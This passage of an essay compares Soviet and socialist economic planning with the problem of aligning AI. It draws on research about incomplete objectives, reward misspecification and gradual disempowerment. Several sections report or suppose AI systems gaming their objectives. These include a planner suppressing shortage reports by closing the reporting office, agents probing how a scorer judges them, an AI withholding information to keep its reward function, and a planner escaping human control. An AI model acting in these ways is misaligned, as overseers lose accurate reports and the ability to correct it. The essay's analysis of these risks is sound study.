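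People might lie to a planner. The AI Economist's planner has data on everything a worker earns, whereas a tax office often has to rely on what people declare. The planning program that Fernández Salguero examined includes a test in which 1,500 simulated people exaggerate their needs by between 15 and 140 percent. On average they do worse than if they had told the truth. But the planner already has an independent estimate of each person's needs, which nobody can tamper with. Weitzman's truthful reporting scheme didn't need an independent estimate of what a factory could make. Everyone in the test also exaggerates at once, so it can't show whether one liar would gain among honest people.

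People in real economies can also organize. Workers form unions, firms fix prices and taxpayers lobby, but the players on Mechanical Turk were told not to communicate, and the players in the common-pool game had no way to do so. Organizing isn't always an obstacle for a planner, since the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people can manage shared resources well by making their own rules. The common-pool experiment deliberately ruled this out, so it can't show whether the AI did better than the players would have done by talking to each other.

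*Law in Silico* (2025) is a partial exception. Its simulated workers, played by language models, can protest or sabotage their employer, and they turned to protest when they thought the law was ineffective. This is more realistic than letting workers choose only their hours, but the agents in Pokhara give reason to doubt that language models would protest as often as real workers.

None of the AI tax planners had to account for people moving abroad. Suppose a town has ten surgeons who each earn 100 coins, and it collects 300 coins by taxing them at 30 percent. Raising the rate to 40 percent would bring in 400 coins if they all stayed. If three left, it would bring in only 280, and the town would have seven surgeons. A planner trained in a simulation where nobody can leave cannot learn this, and it would choose 40 percent if its goal were to raise more revenue.

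## Whether planning an economy and aligning an AI are the same problem

A town that tells a tax program to raise as much revenue as it can probably also wants to keep its surgeons, but the instruction leaves that out. An economist would call the instruction an incomplete contract. An AI researcher would say the town had misspecified the reward function, the formula that scores the program's actions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that these problems closely resemble each other, and that AI researchers can learn from decades of work on contracts by economists and lawyers.

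### A contract with gaps

Nobody can write a complete contract, one that states what people receive for every action they might take in every possible situation. Even a simple agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The parties can't foresee every case, detailed drafting costs money, and a court can't enforce a term about something it can't observe. Designers of reward functions also overlook things and run out of time, and they want some things that nobody knows how to teach a machine. When OpenAI rewarded a program with the points in a boat-racing game, the program went in circles hitting targets and never finished the race.

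*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to language models. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, build a reward function from their choices, and train the model to score well on it. The model may then learn to write long answers because they score higher, even if they don't help the user more.

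Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a contract is incomplete, it can be better to reward a measurable task less, so that people don't neglect the tasks nobody can measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be wiser. Soviet planners instead tied much of a director's income to a few plan targets.

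An owner who can't supervise a manager can also sell the firm to the manager, who then has every reason to run it well. A socialist planner can't do this without giving up common ownership. The counterpart in AI is to make the program's goal include everything its owner cares about, but nobody can write all of that down.

People also rely on rules outside the contract. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. The robot will knock over the vase, because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A human mover with the same contract will walk around it, since breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult such rules.

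Soviet history suggests that people can know an unwritten rule and still break it. The officials in Kalinin who counted inedible meat toward their target surely knew that meat was supposed to be eaten, but they ignored this because missing the target seemed more dangerous. Language models have learned a great deal about human norms since 2018, including that people don't like broken vases, so the harder problem now is making sure the models follow them.

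### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out mathematically when an incomplete objective does harm. They model a world with limited resources, several things that people value, and a program whose objective includes only some of those things.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers tell the program to maximize only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The following path is invented but respects that limit.

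| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Program's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The program's score rises at every step. The true value also rises at first, because revenue and engagement were scarce, but then falls below its starting point. In the last step, the program gains 0.14 points by destroying 2 points' worth of diversity and well-being. It keeps going until then because it can trade any remaining diversity for a little more revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a program converges, everything its objective omits will be at its minimum.

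The minimum in this example is zero, which limits the damage. The damage can grow without limit if at least one omitted attribute can fall very low and the exchange eventually loses more value than it gains. In mathematical terms, for any level of value, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be compact. This roughly means that if the program pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. It is usually enough that each further unit of a good adds less value or takes more resources to produce than the one before.

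Suppose a town can make 10√d units of bread by doing d units of damage to its river, and each unit of damage cancels out the value of one unit of bread. With 25 units of damage, it gets 50 units of bread, for a net gain of 25. With 100, it gets 100 units of bread and gains nothing. With 400, it gets 200 units of bread, for a net loss of 200. A program that maximizes only bread will keep increasing the damage past 400 until the river can't get any worse.

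The theorem applies to any fixed objective that leaves something out, however clever the program. But it assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources. In a real economy, some things the objective omits also help to produce what it includes. A planner that counts only bread will still keep the bakers healthy if sick bakers bake less. The danger is greatest for things that production doesn't need, such as a clean river downstream of the bakery, or the bakers once machines can do their work.

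An objective can fail even when it includes the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a useful step can make a program stop at that step. Suppose a planner earns 100 points for each finished railway, which takes 40 months to build, and 5 points for each month it holds a large stock of steel. Building railways uses up the steel and earns an average of 2.5 points a month, so the planner scores higher by keeping the steel and never building anything.

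Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to have the program leave everything outside its objective exactly as it was, so that each increase in its score is a real improvement. This is hard to arrange, because designers would need a way to protect things they hadn't thought of. The second is to have people revise the objective at regular intervals. The website's designers could start with revenue and engagement, notice when these are no longer scarce, and change the instruction. This works if the program doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react.

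Combining the two remedies gives the best possible result in their model. In each round, the program shifts resources from the attribute that is worth least per unit of resources to the one that is worth most, and leaves the rest alone. Cockshott and Cottrell's planners do something similar when they move labour from products that sell for less than their labour content to products that sell for more. So a planned economy with good feedback could avoid much of the harm that the theorem predicts, at least for goods that people buy. But the program also has to let people change its objective.

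### Aligned with whom?

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, counting everyone it affects. In one example, Mark builds a program that maximizes engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarization. If this dismays him, the program has failed at direct alignment. If he doesn't care and leaves it running, the program has failed only at social alignment, because it is doing what he wants.

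Korinek and Balwit say that social alignment generally needs outside intervention through laws and social norms, because operators don't bear all the costs they impose on others. Socialists propose to make society itself the operator. Korinek and Balwit also describe this case, in which social alignment is no harder than direct alignment. Society would need a complete and consistent ranking of all the relevant choices, and would have to create, operate and fully control the AI. They regard this as an ideal benchmark and don't expect anyone to achieve it.

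A society may have no consistent ranking of its options even if each of its members has one. Suppose three citizens vote on what to do with some spare labour.

| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Housing | Hospitals | Parks |
| Ben | Hospitals | Parks | Housing |
| Carla | Parks | Housing | Hospitals |

A planner that follows the majority can be left with no best choice. This happens if, among three people, Anna and Carla prefer housing to hospitals, Anna and Ben prefer hospitals to parks, and Ben and Carla prefer parks to housing. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the result. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow, who later advised Kennedy on Soviet cybernetics, proved that no general method of combining rankings meets a few reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result.

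Korinek and Balwit propose that an AI follow the partial ranking on which nearly everyone agrees, for instance that it is good to save lives, and leave the rest to politics. Benanav's boards would work in close to the same way. The proposal is sensible, but it is little help with most of a planner's decisions, since few people have a firm view on whether a district needs housing or a park.

The assumption about control is just as demanding, because in practice specific people have to operate the AI on society's behalf. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist in that position would become a dictator if society's wishes changed or the altruist had misunderstood them. The risk is greatest when there is no democratic process to correct the mistake.

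LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, sorts alignment failures along three axes: whether the formal objective matches the real one, whether people have the information to check the system, and whose interests count (the "principals"). A system can do well on two axes and fail on the third. The programs some police forces use to predict crime from past arrests have problems on the first two. Arrests are a poor measure of crime because they partly reflect where officers have patrolled, and residents of heavily policed districts can rarely inspect or correct the program.

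The axes fit Soviet planning well. A target in tons was a poor objective, ministries lacked information about spare capacity, and when supplies ran short, planners usually cut deliveries to consumer sectors. Better computers would have helped with at most some of these problems.

LaCroix also expects alignment to get harder as a system becomes more general, works in more settings and affects a wider range of people. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because its goal was precise and few people had a direct stake in it. Kantorovich's plywood problem was easy for the same reasons. An AI that planned a whole economy would be about as far from these cases as possible. LaCroix concludes that institutions will have to keep managing misalignment, since nobody can solve it once and for all.

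### A planner that people cheat and a planner that cheats

The comparison is weaker when it comes to cheating. The people below the planners gamed the targets because their pay and careers depended on them. Kantorovich's method and Cybersyn's software had no aims of their own. A linear program calculates a plan and stops, and it has no motive to hide the plan or resist being switched off.

Economists assume that employees have their own interests and need a reason to serve their employer, whereas an AI has, in principle, only the goal its designers gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this "a seemingly critical difference" between contracts and AI. LaCroix similarly writes that artificial agents have no intrinsic values. If this held in practice, an AI planner would be more loyal than any Soviet official, and replacing the factory directors with AI as well would remove most of the cheating.

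But developers don't write the goals of a modern AI system into it directly. They reward some of its behaviour, and training strengthens whatever produced the reward. Suppose developers train a planner to reduce the shortages that shops report, and the shops in training always report honestly. The planner might learn to prevent shortages or to prevent reports of shortages. Both aims earn the same score in training, so the developers can't tell from the score which one they have produced. In a real economy, a planner with the second aim could improve its score by closing the office that collects the reports.

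There is already some evidence that AI systems can acquire aims nobody intended. Stańczak and colleagues mention research on models that complied with a training objective without adopting the goals behind it. The independent evaluator METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents that attacked another company's systems seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer judged their work. Soviet enterprise directors had a similar interest in how their work was judged. This is different from a desire to rule, but an AI planner focused on its score would still be dangerous if it controlled the statistics.

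The Soviet bonus for honest forecasts relied on managers wanting money, so planners could work out how managers would respond to it. Nobody can design such a bonus for an AI without knowing what it wants. Changing the incentives later may also be harder with an AI. A developer can simply rewrite an AI's reward function, whereas an employee usually has to be paid to give up a contract, but an AI that expected the rewrite might withhold information to keep its present reward function. Soviet managers also resisted systems that threatened their control of information, but the government could always dismiss them.

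The political scientist James Hanley argues against AI planning on the grounds that the planner might have aims of its own. *Can Artificial Intelligence Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem?*, his essay for the American Institute for Economic Research, begins with the Machines that run the world economy in a story by Isaac Asimov. Hanley argues that the programmers of such machines would have to decide how much a life is worth and whether suburbs are wasteful, and would bring their own values to these decisions. He expects that politicians would then interfere. A member of Congress with steelworkers in the district, for example, would demand a bonus for domestic steel, and others would agree in exchange for favours of their own. Only a planner that had escaped human control would be safe from this, and its interests might differ from ours.

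Hanley is right that an AI planner isn't neutral just because it is a machine. But he treats every change to the program as corruption, when some are corrections. By his own account, ChatGPT once gave him an argument for killing old academics, and a few days later it refused to. He offers this as proof that people can always tinker with a program, but the change was clearly an improvement. Voters can fix a planner through the same access that lets the steel industry distort it. A country could make changes slow and public, as many do with their constitutions. This would hinder lobbyists more than voters, and it would keep people in control without letting every member of Congress alter the planner.

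### When the state no longer needs workers

People could lose control of an automated economy even if every AI in it did as its operator asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. For more than a century, about 60 percent of national output in the United States has gone to labour. States also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and any of them can refuse. The sociologist Charles Tilly thought this dependence was an important reason states came to respond to their citizens.

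Some governments already depend less on their citizens because they live on oil revenue. They don't need to tax their citizens much, and they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to put many more governments in this position. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, 60 of which are wages, and taxes wages at 30 percent. If the government neglects schools and hospitals until workers earn a tenth less, it loses 1.8 units of revenue. If AI does most of the work and wages have fallen to 5 units, the same neglect costs it 0.15 units. The government may still care about its citizens, but it has little financial reason to.

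Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the owners of the machines and paying everyone an income would only move the problem to the state. People would have lost their economic influence over the government, and the government could now influence them by threatening to stop their payments.

Fully automated socialism would start from that position. The state, or some other common institution, would own the machines, decide what they make and distribute the results. People who disliked its decisions could neither strike nor look for another employer. The argument applies most strongly to proposals like Bastani's, in which machines replace nearly all human work, and much less to Cockshott and Cottrell's economy or Benanav's, where people still do most of it.

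In the Chilean strike of October 1972, the truck owners and the workers who kept the factories open both got their power from their work. With driverless trucks and automated factories, the truck owners would have lost that power, which a socialist might welcome, but the workers would have lost it too.

Two cases count against the argument. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments treat them with great care because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after oil made it rich, although it had been one long before it found the oil. However, both cases come from states that still depend on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so they can't show what would happen in a state that depended on none of these. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress, but the argument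 requires progress to continue only until machines can do most jobs better or more cheaply than people.

### Votes instead of strikes

Socialists can reply that workers need to strike because someone else owns the machines. If everyone owned them together, people would receive what the machines produced as a right and would vote on how to use the machines. Jeff Kellick's *AI, Technocracy, and the System Question* summarizes a common version of this view, in which democratic processes set the priorities and limits, algorithms find the best allocation within them, and continuous feedback corrects the results.

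This is a good reply to the objection that people without jobs would have no claim on what the economy produces, but it explains less about what would make the state honour that claim. A vote matters only if somebody carries out the result. A government that loses an election and refuses to leave needs soldiers and officials who will obey it, and human ones may refuse, while machines will obey whoever controls them. Legal ownership wouldn't help much either, since Soviet citizens in theory owned nearly everything.

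Kulveit and colleagues also describe a less visible way that votes could stop mattering. In their scenario, elections go on as before, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Citizens can't follow the reasoning, and anyone who tries to review it needs another AI. The same systems may also influence what citizens want, which is a worse problem if Morozov is right that values are formed in use.

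Common ownership could therefore replace the power to strike only if control of the machines were divided. Cities might own power stations and data centres, and courts might have their own technical staff. A central government that wanted to ignore an election would then need the cooperation of many people who could refuse. Dividing control would make planning less efficient, because each of these bodies could also block a sensible plan.

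Socialists can also point out that capitalism has an alignment problem of its own. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, a newsletter essay, treats AI alignment as a special case of a larger problem built into capitalism. The essay doesn't idealize planning. It opens with Soviet drivers who had no windshield wipers because thieves stole them and new ones were hard to find. Markets reward companies for profit, which is only a stand-in for what people need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that even a perfect market, with complete competition and information, maximizes a measure of welfare that weights people by what they owned at the start, so those who owned little count for little. Some things people value, such as caring for their own children, can't be fully traded.

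In economic theory, a society can get any distribution it wants from a perfect market by first changing who owns what. Defenders of markets can therefore accept the criticism and propose redistribution instead of planning. They can add that a market contains many companies with separate plans, so one company's mistake does less damage than a national planner's. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't help when all the companies profit from the same harm, as they do when fuel is cheap and nobody has to pay for carbon emissions.

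Automation would also shrink the market's advantage. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and most consumers get their money from work. If wages fell towards zero and nothing replaced them, companies would increasingly produce for the owners of AI systems, or for the systems themselves. Prices would still reflect which materials were scarce, but they would be a poorer guide to what most people needed.
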